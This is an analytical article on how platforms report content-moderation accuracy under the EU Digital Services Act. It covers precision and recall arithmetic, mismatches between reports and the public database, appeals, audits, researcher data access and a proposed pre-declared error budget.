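Facebook's systems can miss almost half of violations and still be almost 100 per cent accurate if violations are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a million posts break a rule. With Facebook's reported precision and recall, its systems would correctly remove 2,600 posts, wrongly remove about 108 and miss 2,400. They would make about 2,508 mistakes in a million decisions, so their accuracy would be 99.75 per cent. Facebook seems to have rounded its figures to two decimal places, which turns 0.9975 into 1.00.

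The same reasoning works backwards. All mistakes are either missed violations or wrongful removals, so:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

For TikTok, this gives a share of about 96 per cent. Far fewer TikTok videos than that break its rules, so if the three figures describe the same items, TikTok must have tested its systems on an unusual selection, perhaps videos it had already flagged. Recall measured on such a selection is probably too high, because the selection leaves out violations that nobody noticed. The implied shares for Pinterest and X are also far too high to be plausible for those platforms' feeds.

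The table therefore cannot show which platform moderates best. Facebook's recall of 52 per cent is much lower than TikTok's 94 per cent. Facebook may have worse systems, or it may have looked harder for the content its systems missed.

Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same items. Precision of 94 per cent and recall of 95 per cent would mean at most about 104 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but accuracy of 84 per cent means 160. Averaging over several classifiers would not explain the difference unless Snapchat weighted them differently for different measures. It may have used separate samples or its own definition of accuracy. Platforms may reissue a report to correct errors or reflect a new method, and Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) came out about five weeks after the original.

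Some of the confusion comes from the template, which requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If a platform tested only removed posts, it would have no missed violations to count, so recall would always be 100 per cent and accuracy would equal precision. To measure recall properly, a platform has to search for violations among the posts it left up, but the template does not specify where or how.

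### Why YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent

YouTube's figures for user content imply that in a set of ten million items, about 108,000 broke the rules. Its automated systems correctly acted on about 160 of those and wrongly acted on about 26 other items. Their accuracy of 98.92 per cent is almost exactly what it would have been if they had taken no action at all.

Trujillo and colleagues do not explain the low recall. Most likely, YouTube counted only violations its software acted on without human review. Google wrote in its earlier report that automated systems detect the overwhelming majority of violating content on YouTube. These systems normally send it to human reviewers and act on their own only "in some cases". If YouTube counted this way, a classifier could find nearly every violating video and still have a recall close to zero, because people made the final decisions. YouTube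 reported a recall of 99.96 per cent for adverts, which would make sense if software makes most of those decisions without human review.

YouTube's figures count against this explanation. In the same set of reports, it recorded a much larger share of its actions on user content as fully automated than it did in the EU's public database. Those actions may include limiting a video's advertising income as well as removing the video, so the two figures could still be compatible.

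If the explanation is right, YouTube's 0.15 per cent mostly reflects how often YouTube lets software act alone, while TikTok's 94 per cent is closer to the share of known violations that its software recognises.

### Accuracy by language

The breakdown by language could show whether a classifier works worse in Maltese than in English, but only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown.

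Snapchat said that it generally does not track the language of posts, or cannot because of the type of content, so it used country as a proxy. That works poorly in a country such as Belgium, where people post in Dutch, French and German. A single figure for Belgium could hide the fact that a classifier works well in French and badly in Dutch.

### Three meanings of "accuracy"

The DSA does not define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues identify three ways a platform could support an accuracy claim under the current rules. It could count how many decisions users successfully challenged, have people re-review a random sample of decisions, or just describe its systems in words. A figure's label may not show which method the platform used. Platforms have published an "automation overturn rate", a "specific accuracy" and an "error rate", which are not equivalent.

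Platforms can easily count successful appeals because they already have the records. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 10,000 removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. If it defines accuracy as the share of decisions that were not overturned, it can report 99.4 per cent, although only 95 per cent of its removals were right. If it judges appeals more strictly and reverses only 3,000, its reported accuracy rises to 99.7 per cent, while 3,000 more wrongful removals remain in place.

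No number of complaints can show that an accuracy figure like this is wrong, because the complaints and the figure come from the same records. If the platform reversed 30,000 removals, it would report 97 per cent accuracy.

An accuracy figure based on a random sample can conflict with the results of appeals. If the sample suggests that 98 per cent of a million removals were right, about 20,000 were wrong. If the platform has reversed 30,000 of those removals on appeal, using the same evidence and the same rule, the two figures cannot both be correct. This is true even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because wrongful removals that nobody appealed would only add to the 30,000.

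Such a conflict shows that something is wrong with the measurements, but not necessarily that moderation is poor. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if moderation gets worse and the sample measures the decline correctly, the estimated number of mistakes and the number of reversals both rise, so no conflict appears. Agreement between the two figures is therefore weak evidence that moderation is good. The figures may also agree because the people reviewing the sample and the appeals misread the rule in the same way.

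When a platform gives only a verbal description, there is nothing to test. The template now requires platforms to give numbers and explain their method, which should make it easier to tell the first two approaches apart. But each platform can still choose between them.

### Meta's precision figure

Outside the DSA reports, Meta publishes a worldwide precision figure. It has people label samples of the posts it acted on, much as it does for prevalence, and gives a range to allow for chance variation between samples. (Its explanation contains an unfortunate slip. In an example with 98 to 99 per cent precision, it describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified".)

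Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the figure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram. It is working to cover the rest. If the missing actions are harder to judge than the others, the published figure is too high. Meta's calculated range does not account for this possibility, or for labellers who misunderstand the rules in the same way.

When Meta first published the measure, for the third quarter of 2025, it wrote that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content, and also that about one removal in ten was wrong. The two figures describe the same mistakes, and both can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose users post 10,000 items and Meta removes 90, nine of them wrongly. Those nine are 10 per cent of the removals but 0.09 per cent of the posts.

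The smaller number is a poor measure of the quality of enforcement, because it would fall if users posted more holiday photos, even if Meta's systems made the same mistakes. Even a tiny percentage can also mean that many people are affected. Meta's users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter. If they produced 200 billion and Meta wrongly removed 0.05 per cent, that would be 100 million wrongful removals in three months.

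In Meta's mid-2026 figures, average precision (the share of removals that were correct) was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. About one removal in 11 on Facebook and one in 12 or 13 on Instagram was therefore a mistake. The averages cover many rules, so precision on hate speech could be much lower.

Facebook reported 96 per cent precision under the DSA, compared with 91 per cent worldwide. The DSA figure covers automated systems in the EU, while the worldwide one also includes human decisions. Human mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If nine in ten removals worldwide were automatic and 96 per cent of those were right, people would have to be wrong in more than half of their removals to bring the total down to 91 per cent. Meta's systems may work better in the EU than elsewhere, or Meta may have calculated the two figures differently.

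### Two records of the same decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. Each statement includes the grounds for the decision, the type of content and whether the platform used automation. The eight platforms submitted 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the template uses the same categories as the database so that anyone can compare the two at scale. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources, whose totals should match, for decisions that platforms made on their own initiative under their own terms.

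| | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
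| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The report and database totals are fairly close for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's adverts. For YouTube's user content, the report contains about 176 times as many decisions as the database.

Some of the mismatch arises because decisions are classified differently in the database and in the platforms' reports. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million decisions in the database to notices of illegal content, but only 2,961 in its report, so it probably classified many of the same decisions differently. However, Snapchat sent the database only 2.45 million statements in total, far fewer than the 19.79 million decisions in its report. LinkedIn also sent far fewer statements than the number of decisions it reported, with 180,000 in total.

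Some platforms also filed late, although the DSA requires them to submit statements "without undue delay". TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and it submitted nothing on 36 days. X's median delay was 30.9 days, after almost two months in which it submitted almost nothing. Delay probably explains little of TikTok's shortfall, because late statements from the first half of the year would have arrived in the second half and partly offset those still missing at the end.

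The two records also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation, yet marked 99 per cent of its statements as cases where people had detected the content and software had partly made the decision. The term "partly automated" is open to interpretation. If a moderator bans one image and software then removes 10,000 copies, a platform could reasonably call the removals either partly or fully automated.

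X's statements are harder to explain. It marked nearly all of them as involving no automation, even though it had usually acted on the day the user posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible. X also labelled almost all the content as synthetic media, meaning a computer had generated or altered it. The researchers gave X's database records one point out of five for quality but gave its transparency report 4.67, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the best score. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare the records and the report.

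These problems affect research that relies on the database. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million statements and found that platforms made the vast majority of decisions automatically and enforced them uniformly across Europe. Their finding on automation depends on how each platform chose to fill in the form. Researchers also cannot settle a disagreement by looking at the posts, because the statements do not identify the posts.

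### What 50 million reversals show

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

This does not mean that 30 per cent of all moderation decisions were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and most never appeal. The eight platforms above filed 630 million statements in six months, nearly four times the number of appeals in two years across all online platforms.

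Google says it may reverse a decision because the user has provided new information, so a reversal does not always correct a mistake. In the first half of 2025, it reversed 247,357 decisions about YouTube content and upheld 193,764, so users won 56 per cent of the cases it decided. Most of the reversals concerned restrictions on earning money from videos. Google said it expected this because creators who earn money have an easy appeals process and YouTube encourages them to use it.

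The Commission's total also covers much more than social media. In the same six months, Google reversed about 1.3 million decisions on Google Maps and about 1.3 million on Google Shopping, each more than five times as many as on YouTube. To learn how often platforms reverse decisions about hate speech or nudity, a reader would need the number of reversals for each rule on each platform and the number of decisions that users could have appealed.

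Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. This suggests that platforms' own reviews leave some mistakes uncorrected, but the disputes are too few and too self-selected for estimating how often platforms are wrong.

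In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms, and the rest removed content that someone had reported as illegal. Accuracy figures therefore mainly measure how consistently platforms apply their own rules, which they can change at any time.

### Counting moderators and describing their training

The template counts a moderator under every language they understand at an upper-intermediate (B2) level. Someone who speaks German, French and English appears three times in the breakdown by language but once in the total. The figures by language therefore show how many people could review posts in a language, not how much time they spend doing so.

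Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English, though only 4 per cent worked exclusively in it. It also uses some of its Spanish and Portuguese speakers for posts from outside the EU, so fewer are available to European users than the reported count. X's reported number of moderators proficient in English was slightly higher than its total number of moderators.

Google's earlier report used a different definition, counting anyone who had reviewed at least ten YouTube videos posted in a language during the six months, sometimes with translation tools. Someone who reviewed one Slovak video every two weeks would count the same as someone who reviewed Slovak videos all day. Even so, the report listed only six people for Slovak and none for Maltese, compared with 246 for German. It listed another 6,908 as "agnostic", mostly because they reviewed material such as nudity that required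 no language skills.

Platforms must also describe the type, frequency and content of moderators' training. In its account from before the template, Google lists a course on the psychological impact of sensitive content, optional sessions on self-compassion and emotional agility, and unspecified training on particular subjects. Google says it takes care to explain the exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, but does not say how moderators should recognise them. The training section covers only Google's own employees, although contractors and temporary staff also work as moderators.

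### What the template leaves out

The template does not require platforms to publish the score at which a classifier removes, demotes or queues a post. It omits ranking weights because it covers moderation, not the ordering of feeds. Platforms must summarise their moderator training, but they don't have to publish the slides, the internal guidelines or the answer key they use to score moderators.

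The disclosure rules are looser still on who makes these decisions. Platforms must give a "high-level description" of how they govern moderation, and the Commission encourages the largest ones to explain where moderation teams fit into the company and how those teams make decisions. The reports have no field for who approved a threshold, when, or on what evidence. Meta's published totals show that removals for hateful conduct fell by more than half after January 2025, but its DSA reports did not have to include the old or new thresholds, or the names of the people who approved the change.

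## Why can outsiders rarely check these choices?

The DSA calls only for "indicators" of accuracy. The European Commission's reporting template also calls for platforms' recall, but outsiders can rarely recalculate that figure. They would need to see both the posts the platform removed and the posts it left up, and know which rules and settings applied at the time. Most platforms keep at least some of this information private.

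### A sample that only the platform can draw

Recall is harder to estimate than precision because it depends on violations that nobody noticed, which are scattered among all the posts still up. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) explain in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the practical way to estimate their number is to label a random sample of those posts.

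When violations are rare, that sample has to be very large. Let p be the share of the remaining posts that break the rule, and let e be the acceptable error as a fraction of p. For an estimate that falls within that error 95 per cent of the time, the number of posts to label is about:

n = (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

If one post in 1,000 breaks the rule and an error of 20 per cent is acceptable, this is about 96 × 999, or 96,000 posts. Wei and colleagues calculate the sample size for several cases:

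| Share of remaining posts that break the rule | Error within 20% | Error within 10% | Error within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

Suppose a platform correctly removed 10,000 posts and left up 10 million, 10,000 of which also broke the rule. Its recall is 50 per cent. A random sample of 96,000 of the posts left up would normally give an estimate between about 45 and 56 per cent. A sample of 1,000 would have a 37 per cent chance of containing no violations, which would give an estimated recall of 100 per cent.

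Moderators in Kenya described a target of 55 seconds per post. At that rate, labelling 96,000 posts to cover one rule would take about 1,470 hours. Separate estimates for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require about 2.3 million labels.

A platform can reduce this work by using classifier scores to choose which posts to sample, as Pinterest does to measure prevalence. In a simulation by Wei and colleagues, the best version of this method halved the number of labels needed. But outsiders can use it only if they have the whole collection of posts to score.

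Outsiders also need a record of the posts that moderators removed. Comments on Reddit are public, so Wei and colleagues could search six of its communities for personal attacks that moderators had missed. They had no complete record of removed comments, so they assumed that every removed comment was a personal attack. This gave them only an upper limit on recall, which ranged from 10 per cent in a community about politics to 84 per cent in one about legal advice. Moderators of the legal community also remove many comments for being off topic, so its true recall could be much lower.

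### What outsiders could measure on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes a live stream of its users' posts and another of the tags its moderation service attaches to them, such as "porn", "rude" or "threat". The app hides a tagged post, adds a warning or shows it normally, depending on the tag and the user's settings.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used these streams to measure precision and recall. They judged 83.7 per cent of 1,000 tagged posts from 2025 to be harmful under Bluesky's policies, a precision of 0.84. They also judged 27 of 1,000 random posts to be harmful. Bluesky had tagged only six of those 27, a recall of 0.22.

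The precision figure weights nine tags equally, although "porn" accounted for about 70 per cent of the tagged posts. The researchers agreed with every "porn" tag they checked but with only 51 per cent of the "rude" ones. Weighting each tag by how often Bluesky used it raises precision to about 95 per cent.

The recall figure rests on only 27 posts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 42 per cent. Ten of the posts were of kinds that Bluesky mostly tags automatically, and its software had caught six. The other 17 were of kinds that usually need a person's judgement, and Bluesky had caught none. The researchers point out that Bluesky's moderators mostly see posts that somebody has reported.

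Harmful posts made up 2.7 per cent of the random sample. The share was this high partly because the tags cover legal adult content. If one post in 1,000 broke a rule, a sample of this size would contain about one violation, too few to estimate recall.

Bluesky has also published the rules that turn an outside company's image classifier scores into tags. For example, an image with a self-harm score of at least 0.96 gets the self-harm tag. Singh and colleagues looked for untagged images that closely resembled tagged ones and found 36 harmful images that both Bluesky and the published rules had missed. In 22 cases, the classifier had given a relevant score below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had recognised something, but Bluesky had no rule for that kind of image.

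Outsiders could therefore trace a missed violation to a number that someone at Bluesky had probably chosen. They could not be certain, because the rules date from April 2024 and Bluesky may have changed them since, but the rules reproduced 93 per cent of Bluesky's tags in the researchers' test.

### Changes without a public record

On most other platforms, outsiders see the number of removals but not the settings behind it. Suppose a platform's daily removals for hate speech fall from 1,000 to 500. Users may be posting half as much hate speech, engineers may have raised the threshold so that the system catches 40 per cent of it instead of 80, or policy staff may have narrowed the rule. The published total would be the same in each case.

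YouTube removed only a quarter as many comments for hate speech in the first quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2024, but slightly more videos, according to Bernard (2025) in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. YouTube had also dropped gender identity from its hate speech policy, a change its risk report did not mention. Bernard thinks the figures raise questions about a change in enforcement, but they cannot show what changed or who decided it.

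Instagram's removals fell even more sharply over four consecutive DSA reports, from 76.3 million to 37.0 million, then 12.1 million, then 6.8 million. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found no explanation in the reports. Spam accounts for almost all of the drop between the second and third reports, so a wave of spam may have ended. The end of a spam wave cannot explain why hate speech removals halved between the third and fourth reports, from 1.45 million to 0.72 million.

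Steady figures are hard to interpret too. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), by Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. Several platforms had described special measures for the elections in their risk reports, but the researchers found no meaningful change in the number or speed of moderation decisions. They could not tell whether the platforms had changed little or the database's format had hidden the changes.

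Even researchers working with a company can miss a change, as the dispute over Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed. Companies can also revise their published explanations. At a workshop described in Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025), participants worried that platforms might quietly change their published risk reports. One team, which included people from Open Terms Archive, began building an independent library of the reports.

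### The company defines a mistake

An outsider who finds the neighbour's screenshot still online cannot be sure the platform missed a violation, because its internal guidelines may allow the post. If an outsider disagrees with a moderator, the company can always reply that the outsider does not know the full rule.

The Bluesky study had this problem despite the open data. Bluesky's public definition of "rude" is one sentence long, and 97 per cent of the "rude" posts in the sample were replies, which the researchers read without the rest of the conversation. They agreed with Bluesky 51 per cent of the time, which could mean that its moderators make many mistakes, or that the moderators had context and guidance the researchers lacked.

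Wei and colleagues argue that a platform's own rules are a practical standard for measuring whether its system does what the company intends. However, the company can change that standard by rewriting a rule. Measuring against the law instead would prevent this, but someone would have to turn each country's legal definitions into instructions that labellers could apply.

### Meta's clean-up of its advert library

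Companies can also influence the evidence that outsiders do see. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search for adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, and Meta feared they would soon force the company to verify every advertiser. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam adverts. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent.

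Internal documents described the aim as making problematic adverts "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such adverts a week, and none in the last four days of the project. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the decline in fraudulent adverts, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

Meta then used the method in other countries, with keyword lists meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also made library searches show only active adverts by default, and its systems began rechecking adverts when they appeared in a search.

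Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that removing scam adverts from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its platforms. He said that staff regularly check the library for scams, and that fewer scam adverts there mean fewer on the platforms.

Stone is right that deleting these adverts protected people from them, but it also made the regulators' searches a poor guide to the adverts that remained. If the regulators' usual searches find 1,000 of a country's 10,000 scam adverts and Meta deletes 990 of those 1,000, the regulators see a fall of 99 per cent, while the total falls by only about 10 per cent. Checking adverts again when someone searches for them has a similar effect, because adverts that nobody looks for do not get the extra check.

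### Audits that platforms pay for

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It has some protections against conflicts of interest. An auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, for instance, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. Auditors also have a legal right to see the relevant internal data, a right few other outsiders have.

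Auditors use their access to check whether the platform meets each of its obligations under the DSA. Some of their tests examine the company's internal controls, such as whether a responsible manager approved a process. Others, called substantive tests, examine the results themselves. The DSA sets no maximum error rate for a classifier, so an auditor has no legal limit to compare a threshold's results with. A platform could pass the audit of its transparency report with a poor recall figure, as long as it reported the figure correctly.

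KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of these audits. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself, so it has an interest in the system's reputation. Auditors gave a positive opinion on 79 per cent of individual obligations, a positive opinion with comments on 15 per cent, and a negative opinion on 6 per cent. Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall.

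The auditors' overall opinions are difficult to compare. X received no negative opinions on individual obligations, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of ongoing European Commission investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. Some auditors also did not say in their reports how they had tested each obligation.

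The rules about feeds require platforms to explain in plain language the main factors in their ranking. Auditors gave no negative opinions on these rules, whereas between 13 and 25 per cent of opinions had been negative the year before. But KPMG found that many platforms still gave too little detail about how much weight each factor had. A platform can therefore pass this part of its audit even if outsiders cannot work out why one post ranks above another.

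The results were worse for the article that requires accuracy figures, with only 43 per cent of auditors' opinions fully positive. Auditors reported missing accuracy and error rates, as well as published figures that did not match the company's internal data. An outsider could notice the missing rates but would have needed the company's records to find the mismatch.

### Checking Instagram against itself

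Sekwenz and colleagues tested how much outsiders can learn by comparing a company's public records with each other. In Instagram's first DSA report, the named categories accounted for 4.9 million of the 76.3 million items removed. The remaining 94 per cent fell under unspecified "other violations". By the fourth report, this share had fallen to about 2 per cent.

The researchers also compared the number of accounts Instagram said it had terminated with the number in the EU's public database:

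| Instagram's DSA report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million |

In the first two rows, millions of decisions appear to be missing from the database, but in the third row the database has more than the other record. When the three periods are combined, the gap shrinks to about 13 per cent, so late filing may explain part of it. One record also counts "account terminations" and the other "account restrictions", which may not cover the same decisions.

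Comparisons like these can reveal bad record-keeping with little effort and without access to any posts, but they cannot show that a threshold is bad. If Instagram wrongly terminated a million accounts and recorded every termination in both places, its records would still match.

### Risk reports without measurements

The largest platforms must also publish yearly reports on the risks their services pose to society and the steps they take to reduce them. These reports could explain why a company chose a particular setting. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), an analysis of how the reports cover elections and public debate, found long lists of safety measures but no baseline figures, no measurable results and no comparison with what would have happened without the measures.

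Readers cannot tell whether a measure worked without comparison data. If a platform demotes misleading posts about voting, they would need to know how many people saw such posts before and after the change, and ideally what happened to a group of users whose feeds stayed the same. Companies often have this information because they routinely run A/B tests.

Meta's 2025 report covers the relaxed rules on immigration and gender that the company announced in January of that year. According to Bernard, Meta says it assessed the risks beforehand and took "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations". Bernard found that no platform seemed fully open about its data and calculations, and that X had blacked out many of its moderation figures. Readers therefore have to rely on Meta's own claim that the measures were effective.

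### Researchers' access to data

Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers can apply to a platform for information that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data, which could include the removed posts and classifier scores needed to check a threshold. Before the DSA, access to this kind of data depended on platforms' voluntary schemes, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

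When researchers request internal data, a national regulator first decides whether they and their project qualify, then sends the request to the platform. The research must concern what the DSA calls systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Many platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of this work.

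In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application their team made on the day the system opened. They wanted to study how people made money from political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which would have helped them judge whether TikTok applied its rules correctly.

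The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026, after about 80 working days. It found, among other things, that the team had not proved its independence from commercial interests, justified the data it wanted or shown that it could keep the data secure. The researchers work full time at two Dutch universities, but they also failed to prove their status because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

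Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They prepared the application like a bid for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that needed help from university lawyers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. But if researchers from a pilot project on Article 40 could not meet the standard, smaller universities and civil society groups will probably struggle too.

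The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. The Commission said these were still being assessed, and the roundtable was meant to help launch the first requests to platforms. The auditors in KPMG's comparison had no real requests to examine because their audits covered an earlier period.

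Access to public data is further along but depends heavily on the platform. According to conference notes on the research blog snurb.info, X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research tool incomplete and buggy, so even approved applicants may not get good data. Public data also leaves out most of what an outsider needs to check moderation, including the posts a platform has removed and the scores its classifiers gave them.

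### What leaks and lawsuits reveal

Most of what outsiders know about specific thresholds comes from leaks and lawsuits. Leaked documents revealed the 95 per cent rule for banning advertisers, and a lawsuit made Meta disclose its threshold for deleting self-harm content. Internal documents can also include what companies leave out of formal reports, such as the options staff considered, the costs they expected and who objected.

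Internal documents can contain measurements that the company never meant to publish. Meta estimated internally that it showed users 15 billion scam adverts a day, according to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*. Its safety staff believed that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Meta's secrets to success*. No outsider could have made the first estimate without access to Meta's advertising data.

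But the documents that become public are not a representative sample. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions about thresholds and puts revenue ahead of safety in 50 of them. If employees leak half of those 50 and 1 per cent of the others, the public will learn of about 35 decisions, 25 of which put revenue first. Readers might conclude that the company does this about 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent. Leaks can prove that a company made a particular decision, but they don't reliably show how often it makes similar ones.

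Leaks also make companies that have not had one look better by comparison. Far more internal documents have become public from Meta than from Pinterest or Snapchat, but this does not show that Pinterest and Snapchat make better decisions.

Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, depends less on what angers employees. Lawyers can ask specific questions that the company must answer under oath. But they ask only about matters relevant to their case, quote the answers that help their client, and may have to black out the rest. The process is also slow. Some of the child safety decisions in the school districts' lawsuit dated from 2020 and 2021, but the public learned of them in 2025, by which time Meta may have changed its settings.

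Even a large leak may not show how a decision was made. Meta's policy staff planned to announce in early 2025 that the company would verify all advertisers, then postponed the announcement and later cancelled it. One of the documents Reuters obtained recorded that the leadership had changed its mind, but not the reason. Staff had also prepared briefing notes for Zuckerberg on how scammers blocked in one country moved to others, but Reuters could not establish whether he saw them.

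### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Platforms have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Someone who knows a classifier's threshold and can see its scores can keep editing a post until it passes. Bluesky publishes its thresholds, and Singh and colleagues compared them with scores they got by running images through a classifier from the company Bluesky uses, without buying special access. An abuser could do the same before posting, editing an image until it passed, for example by lowering its self-harm score from 0.97 to 0.95.

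Publishing a threshold is less risky if the classifier is private, because someone who cannot see the scores can do little with a threshold of 0.96. Abusers can still post variations and see which ones stay up, whether or not the company publishes its threshold. The risk also depends on what is published. A list of the signals that expose a fake account would help a scammer immediately, while last year's error rate would not. X withheld its ranking weights in January 2026 for security reasons but published them in August, so it evidently came to consider that risk acceptable.

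Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing the posts themselves. A random sample of 96,000 posts could include medical details, pictures of children and messages meant only for friends. Removed posts may contain images of abuse or false accusations against named people. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began with a researcher, who collected data on millions of users through a personality quiz and passed it to the political consultancy. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that access to sensitive data needs strict safeguards, even though those safeguards contributed to their own rejection.

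The safeguards also make research harder to check. If a contract forbids researchers from sharing a platform's data, other scientists cannot repeat the analysis, and readers have to trust the researchers instead of the company.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor could save years of work by copying a good ranking system, and the DSA lets platforms ask regulators to change a data request that would expose confidential information. This argument is much weaker for error rates, since a rival would gain little from knowing how much Maltese hate speech Facebook's classifiers miss. Platforms such as X may also cut confidential information, including moderation figures, from the public versions of their risk and audit reports, but they must send the full versions to the Commission and their national regulator.

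## What would transparency about these choices require?

A platform does not have to show everyone the same records. A regulator can see an exact threshold that would help scammers, while the public sees how many mistakes the platform makes at that threshold. One possible division is:

| Choice | The public | Vetted researchers | Regulators and auditors | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Error targets, removals and reversals for each rule | Samples of posts with their scores | Exact thresholds, and results at nearby ones | Linking records, labelling samples |
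| Ranking | Goals, weights and guardrail limits | Results of tests on safety changes | The same results, plus changes that managers rejected | Easier gaming of the feed, help for competitors |
| Training | Guidelines, old test cases, quality targets | Posts to relabel without seeing the moderators' decisions | Current test cases and moderators' scores | Training and labelling time, exposure to disturbing posts |

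### An error budget declared in advance

The DSA requires platforms to publish results but not to state their targets beforehand, so a platform can report results without a target to judge them against. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare an error budget, b, before the period begins. If a platform aims for 97 per cent of its removals to be right, b is 3 per cent.

Outsiders then need two counts. D is the number of automated removals, and R is the number of those removals that the platform later reversed on appeal. Some reversals do not correct a mistake, because the platform restored the post out of goodwill, the user supplied new evidence or the rule had changed. If ε is the share of reversals like these, the platform missed its target when:

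(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In the paper's example, a platform with a 3 per cent error budget removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7 per cent of the removals were wrong. The budget allowed 30,000 mistakes, so the platform missed its target if at least 30,001 of the reversals corrected one. To dispute that it missed the target, the platform would have to show that at least 36.2 per cent of the appeals it granted did not correct a mistake (1 − 30,000 / 47,000). Readers can judge whether that is believable without knowing the true share, ε. A platform can measure ε by having reviewers judge a sample of granted appeals again, under the original rule and without knowing the outcome.

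The check can also reveal a failure early, because the count of reversals only goes up. A platform that will end with 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 after about 64 per cent of them, and one that will end with 150,000 passes it after 20 per cent. Users in the EU have six months to complain, but a badly failing system could miss its target within weeks.

R must count only reversals of the removals in D, whenever the reversals happen. If a platform compares June's reversals with June's removals, a faulty classifier in May can make June's removals look less accurate than they were. The platform's records may also mix successful appeals with posts it restored in bulk after switching off a classifier. Agarwal and colleagues consider this sort of mismatch the most likely reason for an apparent failure, so they would check for it first.

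### Why selective appeals do not spoil the check

People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes, so nobody can use their success rate to estimate the total number of mistakes. The reversal check counts only mistakes the platform has admitted, which gives a minimum. If a platform reversed 47,000 of 1 million removals on appeal, it made at least 47,000 mistakes. The other 953,000 removals may all have been right or may include thousands more mistakes.

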